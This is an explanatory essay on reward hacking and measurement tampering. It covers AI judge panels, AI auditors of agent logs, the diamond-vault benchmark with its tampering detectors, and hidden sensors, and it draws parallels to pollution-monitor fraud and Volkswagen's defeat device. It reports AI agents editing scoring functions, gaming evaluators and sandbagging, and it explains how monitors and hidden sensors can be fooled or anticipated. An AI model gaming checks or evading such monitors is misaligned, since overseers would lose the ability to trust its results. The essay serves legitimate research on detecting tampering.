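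*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) explains both halves of this result mathematically. As the panel grows, training against it approaches the result of training on the true reward if the reward models' errors are unbiased, but reward hacking persists if the models share errors.

In a January 2026 experiment, described in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts trained a small Qwen model to solve grade-school math problems without using the correct answers. An evaluator read each solution and the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward rose with the probability the evaluator gave to "Yes". When the Qwen model served as its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, but with further training it collapsed while the reward continued to rise. The solutions had filled up with empty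 assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer."

Rentschler and Roberts then added three evaluators from other model families (Llama, SmolLM3 and Mistral) and averaged the four rewards. The reward became smoother, but accuracy eventually collapsed again. The Qwen model had found patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators endorsed even when the solution was wrong. One evaluator was the model being trained, which weakens the panel, but training did not change the other three. In the single-evaluator version, supplying the correct answer for 1% of the problems largely prevented the collapse.

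*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty graders and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Training can tolerate many random mistakes. In one study, a model trained with rewards reversed on 40% of the questions scored 72% on a math test, compared with 76% when trained with correct rewards. Errors that a model can learn to trigger are much more harmful, and some can be triggered in judges from several model families. Answers consisting of only a single symbol or a stock opening phrase had average approval rates of up to 81% from a Llama judge, 67% from a Qwen judge and 15% from GPT-4o.

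### When a panel is worth having

Panels are most useful against tricks that work on only one judge. If the developer averages the scores of nine judges, a trick that adds nine points to one judge's score adds only one point to the reward. Honest improvements raise every judge's score, so training may favor them instead.

An experiment by Egashira and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi review, suggests that reducing the reward from a trick can be enough to stop a model from using it. A model's accuracy fell from 86% to below 1% when the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python". When an error of this type worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it, because the extra reward was too small.

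A developer who uses a panel also doesn't need to know which judge is best. Kohli's best single judges matched or beat the panel, but identifying them required the correct answers. In Afrin and Shihab's math test, the judge that had done best on a separate set of problems overrated its chosen answers more than the full panel did. A developer who can't rank the judges can get most of the available benefit from a panel of three to five. Five of Kohli's nine judges provided 90% of the full panel's effective number.

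### False alarms from AI auditors

Developers also use language models to check agents' logs for cheating. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) tested several models on logs labeled by human reviewers at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. In one log, OpenAI's o3 had edited the function that scored its program so that every submission would pass, and every model tested caught it.

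With the threshold set so that auditors wrongly flagged 5% of innocent logs, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do. Catching more meant raising more false alarms. The detector prompt in *RH-Detect* (2026), a set of tests for such auditors, asks for a probability between 0 and 100 instead of a verdict, so the developer can adjust this tradeoff by choosing how high the probability must be before a person reads the log.

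A 5% false-alarm rate can make most alarms false when cheating is rare. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. Suppose an auditor reads 1,000 such sessions, catches all 20 bad ones and wrongly flags 5% of the other 980. It raises 69 alarms, of which 49 are false.

The false alarms may also be more common on honest work that failed, since a failed attempt can look like cheating. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) therefore counts false alarms on honest failures separately from those on honest successes. It found that a more capable monitor was better at telling reward hacking from honest failure.

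Requiring a second auditor to confirm each alarm would cut the 49 false alarms to about two if the auditors' mistakes were independent. If their false alarms had a correlation of 0.44, as the errors of Kohli's judges did on RewardBench, about 23 would remain. The second auditor would also miss some real cases.

Hall and Thompson concluded that AI auditors are not yet suitable where nearly every case must be caught, but are very useful for estimating how common bad behavior is. An estimate requires knowing only how many false alarms to expect, not which alarms are false. In the example, the auditor flags 6.9% of sessions. Subtracting the 5% false-alarm rate leaves 1.9%, and dividing that by 0.95 (the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate) gives the correct figure of 2%.

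But this works only if the false-alarm rate is the same on the new logs as on the labeled ones. If the rate on the new logs is 6%, the auditor flags 7.9% of sessions, and the same calculation gives 3%, which is 1.5 times the true rate. The rarer the behavior, the more this error matters. A developer can check the false-alarm rate by having people review a random sample of sessions, including some that the auditor did not flag.

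## The diamond vault benchmark, where every measurement can be faked at once

In 2021 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, published a thought experiment about an AI that guards a diamond. The AI controls a vault full of machinery, and its owners watch the vault through cameras. They reward the AI whenever the diamond appears safe. The AI can earn the reward by keeping thieves out, or by letting a thief take the diamond and putting a picture of it in front of the cameras.

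The owners could add more cameras, microphones or seismographs. Each new sensor rules out some tricks, but an AI that understands the vault better than its owners may find one that still works. In an extreme case, tiny machines replace everything in the room with copies that pass any test the owners think of. If the owners break an egg to check that the room is real, the machines produce the sound of a cracking shell and then a yolk. Nobody can build such machines, so the example is relevant only to whether sensors could rule out tampering in principle. A more practical worry is that the AI might search for sensors and tamper with each one it finds.

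The AI's internal state may contain the diamond's location, since the AI has to keep track of the diamond to fake its presence convincingly. Researchers call the problem of extracting such information *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK. A solution would let the owners check the AI's internal state as well as the sensors.

### Three measurements of one vault

Roger and colleagues turned the story into a test in 2023. In their version, the vault is a list in a short Python program, and the diamond is an item on the list. A "protector" and then a "robber" each run a few lines of code, which can change the list or the functions that measure it. The program then takes three measurements:

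- the greatest shine of any item, which is 5 if the diamond is there
- the greatest hardness of any item, which is also 5 if the diamond is there
- a text description of the vault, which should contain the word "Diamond"

In one example, the protector adds a piece of shiny glass to the end of the list, and the robber runs a command that removes the last item. The robber gets the glass, the diamond stays, and all three measurements are positive.

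In another example, the protector fools each measurement separately. It replaces the shine function with one that always returns 5, puts a rock as hard as a diamond at the front of the list, and replaces the text description with a fixed phrase that mentions a diamond. The robber runs the same command as before, but the last item is now the diamond. All three measurements are still positive, so this is a fake positive. If the protector had left out any one of these changes, one measurement would have turned negative.

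The researchers wrote 105 templates for such actions. Programs built only from the 29 easy templates never make a missing diamond look present, so their measurements always match the ground truth. These programs are the *trusted data*. Programs that can also use the 76 hard templates are the *untrusted data*, and developers must build a detector without knowing which of these programs' measurements are accurate. The split represents training an AI first to copy people, whose actions other people can follow, and then on rewards until its actions become hard to understand.

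Each version of the training data contained 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones. Of the untrusted programs, 40% were real positives, 10% were fake positives, 35% had three negative measurements, and 15% had measurements that disagreed. A developer who accepted every untrusted program with three positive measurements would have been wrong one time in five. The researchers chose these proportions and wrote the tricks themselves, so the data are not evidence of how often a real agent would tamper or fail.

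### Using disagreement to find tampering elsewhere

Disagreement can't reveal an error that every sensor shares, but Roger and colleagues used cases where the sensors disagreed to find tampering in cases where they agreed. If the hardness measurement indicates a diamond and the other two don't, someone has probably tried to fake a diamond and failed. A developer can collect these failures without knowing the ground truth. A detector trained on them may then recognize successful attempts.

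The detector is a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a text. Roger and colleagues built it in four steps:

1. They trained a language model to predict the measurements from the code, using both trusted and untrusted programs.
2. They froze the model and recorded its activations at the point where it predicts whether all the measurements will be positive.
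3. They trained a probe to distinguish trusted programs from untrusted programs whose measurements disagree, leaving out all other untrusted programs.
4. They applied the probe to untrusted programs with three positive measurements. A low score suggests a fake positive.

In the simplest form of such a probe, the score is *p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where *h* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are numbers that training adjusts, and σ is a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Training minimizes the average of

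−*z* log *p* − (1 − *z*) log(1 − *p*),

where *z* is 1 for a trusted program and 0 for one whose measurements disagree. This penalizes the probe heavily for confident mistakes.

The method relies on two assumptions. The first is that the model must compute what happens to the diamond to predict the measurements, so its activations contain that information. The second is that successful tampering produces activations similar to those produced by failed tampering. This is plausible for the vaults, where faking three measurements usually takes the same kinds of tricks as faking one or two.

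Roger and colleagues acknowledged that asking a large language model whether the diamond is there would solve some of the datasets. They ruled this out because they were interested in cases where a model understands more than people do and might answer with what a person would believe after looking at the evidence. They used small models, with between 350 million and 7 billion parameters, that had to learn the task from the measurements.

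### Three other datasets

Roger and colleagues built three more datasets with the same division into trusted and untrusted data.

| Dataset | Outcome | Measurements | How a fake positive arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated stories | An AI in a story earns a required profit | What an auditor would find on the bank's website, in a call to the bank and in the transaction records | The AI forges the website, the call and the records |
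| Text properties | A text meets a certain condition, which triggers three changes to it | Whether the changed text contains positive emotions, predictions and a reference to a film | Other conditions trigger similar changes |
| Function correctness | A program is correct | The results of 5 to 10 tests | A wrong program passes every test |

The stories are the closest to a real audit, where forged bank evidence is a familiar problem. But OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the stories, decided what the auditor would find and supplied the ground truth. If GPT-4 misunderstood a story, the error could affect both the measurements and the answer the researchers checked them against, much as AI judges share errors.

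One program in the function correctness data is supposed to add two numbers but instead doubles the first. It passes both of its tests, 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. The trusted programs in this dataset are at most four lines long, and the researchers removed any short program that was wrong but passed some of its tests.

### How well the detector worked

The researchers graded each detector by its *real-versus-fake AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen real positive a higher score than a randomly chosen fake one. For example, if three real positives score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and two fake positives score 0.6 and 0.1, the real positive scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

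The researchers compared each detector with simple baselines, such as a model trained only on the trusted data. They also trained a probe on the true answers for untrusted data. A developer would not have those answers, but the probe's score sets a ceiling on what a detector could achieve.

*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) later repeated both tests, and the disagreement probe scored 0.95 on the vaults and 0.86 on the stories. On the vaults, the probe was far better than the baselines. The 2023 paper is inconsistent about whether the probe came close to the ceiling. On the stories, it was the best technique, but the ceiling was nearly perfect. Some baselines scored below 0.5 on the stories, meaning they tended to rank fake positives above real ones.

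On text properties, the probe beat the baselines but fell well short of the ceiling. On function correctness, no technique closed the gap between the simplest baselines and the ceiling, and the disagreement probe did worse than the baselines. The language models were poor at predicting which tests a program would pass, so their activations may have contained little information about whether the program was correct.

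With an AUROC of 0.95, the numbers of fakes accepted and real positives rejected depend on where the developer sets the threshold. If the scores of real and fake positives follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that lets 5% of the fakes through also rejects about a quarter of the real positives. Out of 1,000 vaults with three positive measurements, of which 200 are fake, as in the training data, the developer would accept about 600 real positives and 10 fakes. This would reduce the share of fakes from 20% to 1.6%, a large improvement, but if each vault represented a day of work, the developer would also discard about 200 days of good work.

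A developer has to set the threshold without knowing which vaults are fake. Roger and colleagues set it by fitting two overlapping bell curves to the scores and treating the lower one as the fakes. They aimed to let through 5% of fakes, and let through 3.8% with one probe and 3.5% with another. They warned that real data might form more than two clusters, which would make the threshold harder to choose.

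The vault results also held for tricks that were not in the training data. The results barely changed when the researchers replaced Python's keywords and symbols with random letters, which suggests that the models relied mostly on patterns in the data and little on what they already knew about code. The results are therefore weaker evidence that a probe can extract a model's understanding of a situation.

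One variation of the stories made the disagreement probe fail. It added a passage to each story stating whether the measurements would disagree and whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering. The probe appears to have learned to detect whether the auditor would find evidence, rather than whether tampering had occurred. A completely successful forgery leaves no evidence for the auditor to find, so such a probe would give it a good score. Training the whole model to detect evidence of tampering, without first training it to predict the measurements, worked much better, with some versions scoring between 0.90 and 0.95.

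### When failed tampering leaves traces

Roger and colleagues argued that tampering might be easier to detect than other things a model knows, because failed tampering leaves different evidence from failed honest work. If two cameras watch a diamond and the AI hacks only one, their pictures disagree. If it hacks both badly, the pictures look fake. If it tries to protect the diamond and fails, the vault is usually empty, and both cameras show that.

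This difference is present in the vault and story datasets, where innocent actions rarely or never make the measurements disagree, but not in the other two. In the text properties dataset, measurements can disagree by chance. In the function correctness dataset, a program with an ordinary bug often passes some tests and fails others. Such programs made up 45% of the untrusted data, and a probe trained on them learns to recognize ordinary bugs.

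The function correctness data also most closely resemble the work of real coding models, so a developer can't treat a mixture of passed and failed tests as a sign of tampering. Running the same tests on two separate machines would produce more useful disagreements. An honest program, right or wrong, should usually get the same results on both, while an agent that had altered the test software on only one would get different results.

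Some tampering may leave no traces even when it fails. A single trick that fools either every sensor or none never makes the sensors disagree, so there are no examples of it to train the probe on. The probe may also have trouble distinguishing a case where thieves try to hack the cameras and the AI stops them from one where the AI hacks the cameras itself.

Training adds another problem. If a developer penalizes an agent whenever its sensors disagree, the agent will produce fewer disagreements, leaving fewer examples for the detector to learn from. Roger and colleagues suggested having people create examples of partial tampering, or training a separate copy of the model with a weaker penalty and running it somewhere safe. They tested neither idea, and none of their experiments trained an agent to evade the detector.

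### Why the measurements agree

The researchers' second argument is about why the measurements agree. In the trusted data, all three are positive because there is a diamond. In the fake positive described above, they are positive for three unrelated reasons: a false shine function, a rock and a fixed phrase. A model that predicts the measurements may represent these reasons differently, even though its predictions are the same.

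The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes a test based on this idea. The developer first uses cases without tampering to find the normal explanation for the model's prediction that the diamond will appear safe, then checks whether that explanation still applies in each new case. This method would not need to learn from examples of failed tampering, but it does need a way to find explanations inside a model.

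Roger and colleagues tried a simple technique based on the same intuition, called exclusion fine-tuning. For untrusted cases where all the measurements were positive, they stopped training the model to predict that outcome, hoping it would fall back on what it had learned about the diamond from trusted data. The technique scored 0.89 on the vaults but did poorly on the stories. A version without one of its main components scored 0.90 on the vaults, so the intended explanation for its success is probably wrong.

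Related experiments on other data have had mixed results. EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* describes tests of detectors on language models trained to behave differently in two kinds of context. On tasks other than arithmetic, the detectors did much worse with Llama 3.1 8B than with Mistral 7B, although the researchers had trained both models the same way. The detectors' performance depended largely on how far apart the two kinds of context were in the model's activations. EleutherAI called the results discouraging. A detector that depends on this distance could fail without warning when a developer switches to another model.

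### Later detectors

When Daniels and colleagues repeated the vault and story tests in 2025, the disagreement probe again performed best, scoring 0.985 and 0.961. They suspected that random differences in the models' initial training explained the improvement over 2023, and cautioned against comparing the two years' results directly. Under the bell-curve assumption used above, a score of 0.985 would mean rejecting about 8% of real positives instead of a quarter, so chance differences in training could matter a great deal to a developer.

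They also tested their own method, ACE, which doesn't use the measurements from untrusted data. In trusted data, "the diamond is there" and "all the measurements are positive" are true of exactly the same cases, so a classifier trained on those cases could learn either one. ACE trains two classifiers that agree on the trusted data, and pushes them to disagree confidently on the untrusted cases where they already disagree most. Ideally, one classifier learns whether the measurements are all positive and the other learns whether the diamond is there.

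ACE came within 0.01 of the disagreement probe on the vaults, and on the stories it was well ahead of the baselines but behind the probe. Since it doesn't need sensors to disagree, it might still work against an agent that never leaves a failed attempt behind. But the developer has to set the minimum share of untrusted cases on which ACE's two classifiers should differ. The researchers set it at 10%, which was close to the actual share of fake positives. A developer wouldn't know that share, and in the researchers' other experiments ACE did poorly when the minimum was set too high.

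*Telling FIBS* (2026) trains probes on statements that are false given the surrounding text. Because the text alone determines the labels, researchers can use the same examples for many models. The probes then monitor a tool-using AI agent, checking each step for harmful actions with the help of a follow-up question. The paper reports that the probes detect sabotage effectively and catch deception that the model doesn't put into words. It uses different data, so its results don't show whether detectors have improved on the vaults or on function correctness.

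### What counts as measurement tampering

Roger and colleagues count subverting several measurements as measurement tampering only if the AI does it on purpose and the measurements are robust enough that they would not all fail by chance. They add that measurement tampering can be a form of *specification gaming*, where an AI exploits a badly written reward, or of *reward tampering*, where it interferes with how the reward is computed. Which one it is depends on how precisely the developer defines the reward.

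One reviewer of the paper found these distinctions too vague. If measurement tampering can be ordinary specification gaming, it is unclear what sets it apart, or in what sense the measurements were robust. In the function correctness data, for example, the program that doubles its first number hasn't interfered with anything. It passes because its two tests are weak. Better tests would expose it, but they would not help against an agent that can change the reported results.

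The reviewer also doubted that developers could build robust, redundant measurements for most important tasks. Roger and colleagues were more optimistic, but only about concrete outcomes that people can check soon after the AI acts. In their example, an AI at a power plant might hack the meters, or buy electricity and resell it instead of generating any. Fuel deliveries, turbine speeds and the grid operator's records could expose either trick. Research is harder to measure because people may not recognize a good intermediate result until someone has solved the whole problem, and adding sensors doesn't help when nobody can define success.

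### Hiding a sensor from the agent

Another proposal is to *hold out* a sensor, which means never using its readings to reward the agent. If the agent earns its reward by fooling the visible cameras, it has no incentive to fool a hidden one. The owners can then compare the hidden camera's images with a visible camera's. If the two cameras are identical and mounted side by side, their images should differ only by a slight shift, so any larger difference suggests tampering. The hidden tests that Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld used to catch cheating coding agents work in a similar way, although they improved detection only a little.

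The main objection is that an agent can fool a hidden camera without trying to. For example, a screen placed far in front of a visible camera and a hidden one blocks the view of both. Adding visible cameras can make this worse by favoring tricks that work on any camera. Suppose an agent needs one hour to fake the picture from each camera, or five hours to make a counterfeit diamond. With three visible cameras, faking the pictures is quicker, and a hidden fourth camera shows the empty pedestal. With ten visible cameras, making the counterfeit is quicker, and the hidden camera is useless because it shows a diamond too.

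This problem is less serious if the hidden sensor measures something different from the visible ones. A counterfeit that only has to look right will probably weigh the wrong amount, so a hidden scale could expose it. The best sensor to hide is one the agent would have to fool separately, no matter what it has done to the visible ones. But different kinds of sensors can be harder to compare. When one camera shows an untouched diamond, it is easier to say what a second camera should show than what a microphone should record.

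A capable agent might also guess that the hidden sensor exists. It could notice the sensor in the room or infer its location from what it knows about its owners, and when in doubt it could act as if the sensor were there. The owners can reduce this risk by installing the sensor after training and by removing information about their past choices from the training data. Keeping the agent from learning that microphones or scales exist is much harder if it must still learn enough about the world to be useful. If the owners penalize the agent during training whenever the hidden sensor exposes tampering, the sensor is no longer held out, and training will favor tricks that fool that sensor too.

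The owners could instead wait until the agent has finished and then run a new test, such as taking an X-ray of the pedestal. To fool it, the agent would have had to prepare for a test that nobody had yet chosen. But if the owners need another AI to design the test, the test itself could do the tampering and make a secure vault look suspicious. They could avoid this by allowing only tests simple enough for a person to understand, but they would then miss some forms of tampering.

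Some people have suggested that the owners keep adding sensors until fooling them all is as difficult as protecting the diamond. The agent would then have no reason to prefer tampering, even if the owners could never detect it. This works only if each new sensor makes the agent's easiest trick harder, which a scale might do but an eleventh camera would not.

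## Air pollution monitors and the Volkswagen emissions tests

The owners of the diamond vault installed their own cameras, but governments that regulate air pollution often leave the measuring to the people they want to check, or tell them when a test will take place. In China, in the United States and at Volkswagen, instruments that the people being checked did not control later revealed pollution that the official measurements had missed.

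A pollution check works only if the polluter can neither tamper with the sensor nor predict when it will run. A polluter who can reach the sensor can change its readings, and one who knows when it will run can cut pollution just for that period. A locked laboratory can prevent tampering, but carmakers can still prepare for its tests if it checks every car in the same known way. A monitor that runs day and night avoids this problem, but local officials with a key to the building may be able to tamper with it.

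### Blue-sky days in Chinese cities

During the 2000s, China's central government graded cities partly on their "blue-sky days", when an index of air pollution stayed at or below 100. Cities measured their own pollution, and nobody outside verified the results. From 2006 to 2010, a city's score for air quality was

20 × (*p* − 0.30) / 0.55,

where *p* was the share of blue-sky days in the year, with a maximum of 20 points at 85%. One more blue-sky day was worth about 0.1 points, whether the index had fallen from 101 to 100 or from 300 to 50. The grades could affect officials' chances of promotion, so officials had a reason to report a slightly lower number on days that had just missed the limit.

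Ghanem and Zhang (2014), in *Effortless Perfection*, looked for signs of this in the reported numbers themselves. They obtained unpublished daily concentrations for 113 cities from 2001 to 2010. They concentrated on PM10, particles no more than 10 micrometers across, which caused about 74% of the days over the limit. For each city, they compared how often it reported concentrations just above the limit with how often it reported concentrations just below. Their statistic was

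θ = ln *f*⁺ − ln *f*⁻,

where *f*⁺ and *f*⁻ are the frequencies just above and just below the limit. If a city reported 40 days just above the limit for every 60 just below, θ would be ln(40/60), or about −0.41.

A city could also gain blue-sky days honestly, for example by temporarily closing factories. That would produce *bunching*, an unusual number of days somewhat below the limit. But nobody controls wind and rain, so the frequency of days should still change smoothly across the limit, and θ should be close to zero. A sharp break exactly at the limit suggests that someone changed the numbers.

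In the main version of the test, Ghanem and Zhang found such a break in 61 cities, about 55% of those they tested. Chance alone would have produced five or six. They found no similar pattern for sulfur dioxide or nitrogen dioxide, which rarely kept a city from reporting a blue-sky day. Suspicious reports were more likely on clear days with little wind, when residents would have had trouble noticing that a number was too low.

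The test needs no second sensor, but it detects only cheating that leaves a break in the data. If a city subtracted the same amount from every reading, it would leave no break, so the test would miss it. The test also does not measure how much pollution a city hid.

### Connecting the monitors to Beijing

In 2012, China began connecting its monitors directly to the central government. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) uses this change to measure underreporting. Local environmental bureaus had previously collected the readings and passed them on, so they could leave out the worst hours or report lower numbers. Under the new system, each station sent its readings in real time, and an automatic alert went out when nearby stations disagreed. The instruments that measured PM10 stayed the same, so a sudden jump in the reported figures would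 have to come from a change in the reporting or in the air.

The researchers compared reports from just before and just after the switch at 654 stations in 123 cities, adjusting for season and weather. Reported PM10 jumped by about 35 micrograms per cubic meter, or 35% of the average level reported afterwards. In cities that switched on their official deadline, and so had not picked a convenient date, it jumped by 57 micrograms. In a separate comparison with cities that had not yet switched, reported pollution remained roughly 24% to 32% higher over the following year.

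Greenstone and colleagues checked whether the air had become dirtier by using satellite measurements of how much sunlight airborne particles blocked. These measurements did not jump when the monitors went online, and neither did readings from monitors that the United States ran at its diplomatic posts in five Chinese cities. Local officials controlled neither the satellites nor the American monitors, so the most likely explanation is that many cities had been underreporting pollution.

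The researchers could estimate the jump separately for 74 cities. It was statistically significant in 33 of them and exceeded 75 micrograms in 12. They found no bunching at the official limits after the switch.

The two studies disagree about where cheating was worst. Ghanem and Zhang found stronger evidence of it in richer cities, while Greenstone and colleagues found larger jumps in poorer ones. The tests may have detected different kinds of cheating. Lowering only borderline readings creates a sharp break at the limit but hides little pollution, whereas a city that lowers every reading hides a lot and may create no break.

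### Cotton yarn in Xi'an

Automatic reporting stopped local officials from editing the readings on their way to Beijing, but some officials could still get to the instruments. In October 2016, police arrested five environmental officials in the city of Xi'an for stuffing cotton yarn into the pipes of air-quality monitors, according to Caixin Global's *Northern China Chokes on Fake Emissions Data* (2017). The yarn filtered out particles before the air reached the sensor. China's Supreme People's Court later published the case as guidance for other courts. According to the court, an official had kept a key to one station and memorized its computer password. The national monitoring center noticed during a routine review that the station's readings were far too low.

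The station ran continuously, so the officials had no gaps between checks to exploit. They could tamper with the sensor, and this worked until other data they could not reach made its readings look suspicious. Using less yarn would have distorted the readings less, and the tampering might have gone unnoticed for longer. Two months after the arrests, China's top court and prosecutors made tampering with monitoring equipment a crime.

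Fraud in environmental monitoring has continued in China, although recent official statements concern monitoring agencies more than city air stations. Xiong (2026), in *China steps up crackdown on fraudulent practices in environmental monitoring*, reports that the environment minister called fraud by these agencies a serious problem in September 2026. A new environmental code, in force since August, bans substituting samples, interfering with sampling and altering monitors' operating conditions. The government's campaign starts with the agencies inspecting themselves and listing their own problems. An agency that fakes data can also fake this list, so the campaign's success will depend heavily on the spot checks that follow. Field experiments in India have tested ways to make pollution auditors more honest.

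### Monitors that ran one day in six

The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decides each year which areas meet national limits on air pollution. An area that fails faces stricter rules for its factories and can lose federal money for highways. State and local agencies run the monitors, many of which collect particles on a filter that a technician has to take to a laboratory. To save money, the EPA let hundreds of sites measure only every sixth day, and it published the dates a year in advance.

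Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to measure pollution on the five days in every six when the monitors were off. The satellite passed over each of 1,193 monitoring sites at about 10:30 every morning. From 2001 to 2013, the air around the sites contained 1.6% more particles on unmonitored days than on monitored ones. Pollution was about the same on all five unmonitored days and dropped sharply on the sixth.

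A six-day pollution cycle has no obvious innocent explanation, and Zou tested for one in several ways. He found no difference around monitors that ran every day, or around more than 800 sites that mostly followed the six-day calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit. When agencies closed monitors, the difference disappeared at those sites, even though the calendar still showed when they would have run.

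After a monitor closed, pollution rose on the days it would have run and hardly changed on the other days. Monitoring had apparently kept pollution down on one day in six and had little effect on the rest.

The difference exceeded 7% when a county's average for fine particles in the previous month was above the annual limit, and disappeared when the county was far below it. Local governments know the previous month's readings, which factories usually don't, and they issue public warnings that ask people to drive less and save energy on days with bad air. Zou found that they were about 10% more likely to issue a warning on a monitored day, which suggests that the schedule influenced about 100 of the 6,232 warnings he studied. These warnings can explain only part of the difference. Large differences were also more common in areas with many makers of wood products, who often have spare capacity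 and can move production from one day to another.

Publishing the monitoring dates can make penalties ineffective. Suppose a polluter gains 10 from each dirty day and loses 80 if a monitor catches it. If the monitor runs on one day in six, chosen at random, the expected loss from each dirty day is 80/6, or about 13, so the polluter does better by staying clean. If the polluter knows the dates, it can pollute on the other five days and gain 50 in every six-day cycle, however large the penalty.

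The real response was much weaker than in this example, probably because drivers, households and many factories either couldn't adjust to the calendar or had no reason to. But a published schedule also makes the monitor's estimate of average pollution less accurate, since monitored days no longer represent the other days. If pollution at ground level followed the pattern in the satellite data, a county with a 7% difference between monitored and unmonitored days that reported exactly the limit of 15 micrograms would have actually averaged about 15.9.

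### What a satellite can miss

A satellite is a good second sensor because no county or factory can tamper with it, but it is also a crude one. It measures the whole column of air between itself and the ground, including particles too high for anyone to breathe. If only half the particles in the column are near the ground, a 1.6% difference in the column could mean a 3.2% difference at street level.

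Zou's satellite data came in squares 10 kilometers wide, too coarse to identify a particular factory, and clouds block the satellite's view. The satellite's schedule is also predictable, and a satellite that passes only in the morning would miss a plant that saved its dirtiest work for the evening. Polluters had no reason to exploit this while regulators ignored satellite data, but they would have one if regulators began using the data to penalize them.

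These weaknesses matter less when researchers average over many sites and years, because most of the errors are unrelated to the monitoring schedule and tend to cancel out. Satellite data can therefore be strong evidence that gaming is happening somewhere but only weak evidence against any single county.

### Newer checks on American monitors

The EPA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, later did a similar analysis site by site for 2016 to 2020 in *Evaluation of the EPA’s Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025). Of 423 sites with intermittent schedules, 151 had significantly worse air when they were off, and 17 had worse air when they were on. Among 609 daily sites, which go offline only for reasons such as maintenance, the numbers were 22 and 24. Gaming would explain why the numbers are so uneven at intermittent sites but not at daily ones.

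The size of the effect is much less certain. Zou found almost no difference at sites that ran one day in three, and suggested that doubling the frequency of checks might remove most of the gaming. The OIG found a 9% difference at sites on that schedule, and its result for sites that ran one day in six was inconclusive. The OIG's national estimates did not control for weather or exclude wildfires.

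They also relied on modeled pollution levels that combine satellite data with readings from ground monitors. If the model includes a monitor's readings only on days when the monitor runs, turning the monitor off could change the estimate even if the air stayed the same. The model, used as a second sensor, would then not be fully independent of the monitor. The EPA told the OIG that its own analyses did not support the findings, but it did not share those analyses.

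The EPA nevertheless stopped publishing the schedule in December 2024. This may have little effect, because anyone who learns one date on a six-day cycle can work out the rest. State and local agencies, whose warnings followed the schedule in Zou's study, also still receive it. Continuous monitors would remove the timing problem. They also cost less, at about $22,000 a year each compared with $41,000 for the filter type. By 2023, only 20% of fine-particle sites still ran intermittently.

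Continuous monitoring can also fail if a company sees the readings live, because it can learn by trial and error which emissions the sensor misses, without touching the sensor or knowing a schedule. In 2017 Texas gave a company access to a nearby monitor's readings every five minutes. According to press reports cited by the EPA OIG, the company allegedly used them to adjust its emissions so that the monitor would record less pollution. Oklahoma gave the same company similar access and withdrew it after receiving a complaint.

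Local agencies can also turn a monitor off. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tested whether monitors stopped running on days when local governments expected bad air, and found suspicious clusters of monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. An EPA analysis found that 79 of 1,343 fine-particle monitoring sites were missing more data on high-pollution days than on other days. The EPA's routine audits are unlikely to catch this. In a 2024 audit of the San Francisco Bay Area's air agency, the EPA examined about 20 data points in detail. The EPA's Office of Inspector General estimates that the Bay Area agency reports about 446,000 data points in three years for fine particles alone.

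### A test that the car could recognize

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed laboratory tests on accurate instruments that the company could not alter. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that software in the cars detected emissions tests and turned the emission controls fully on only during them. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, gases that irritate the lungs and help form smog. The first allegations, in September 2015, covered about 482,000 cars in the United States, according to Automotive Fleet's *VW, Audi Diesels Circumvented Clean-Air Regs* (2015).

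Volkswagen's software could easily detect a laboratory test. In the laboratory, a car's driven wheels turn on rollers while a driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds without steering. The software detected the test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running, so Volkswagen did not need to know the test date in advance.

In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in three diesel cars and measured the exhaust while driving in California and, with one car, as far as Seattle. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times the limit, although both had passed when the researchers tested them on rollers in a laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so road driving alone could not explain the Volkswagens'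 excess emissions.

Three cars are a tiny sample, but every car of a given model runs much the same software, and a fifteenfold excess is too large to blame on a faulty part or an unusual driver. A much smaller effect, such as gaming that changes pollution by 1.6%, takes years of data to detect.

Volkswagen at first blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulators tested the updated cars and still found too much pollution. In September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its 2016 models, the company admitted that it had used software to cheat the test. The scandal cost Volkswagen more than $30 billion. A penalty that large would deter almost any company that thought it had a real chance of being caught, but for years the official test was very unlikely to detect Volkswagen's software.

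### What road tests catch

A week after the allegations became public, the EPA told carmakers it would add new checks for such software but refused to say what they would involve, according to NACS's *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions* (2015). The secrecy made the tests harder to foresee without making them more frequent.

The European Union began requiring road tests for the approval of new car models in September 2017 and extended the requirement to all new cars two years later. A tester drives the car for 90 to 120 minutes on city streets, country roads and motorways while a portable instrument measures the exhaust. The rules at first allowed up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, partly because portable instruments are less precise, and later reduced this allowance.

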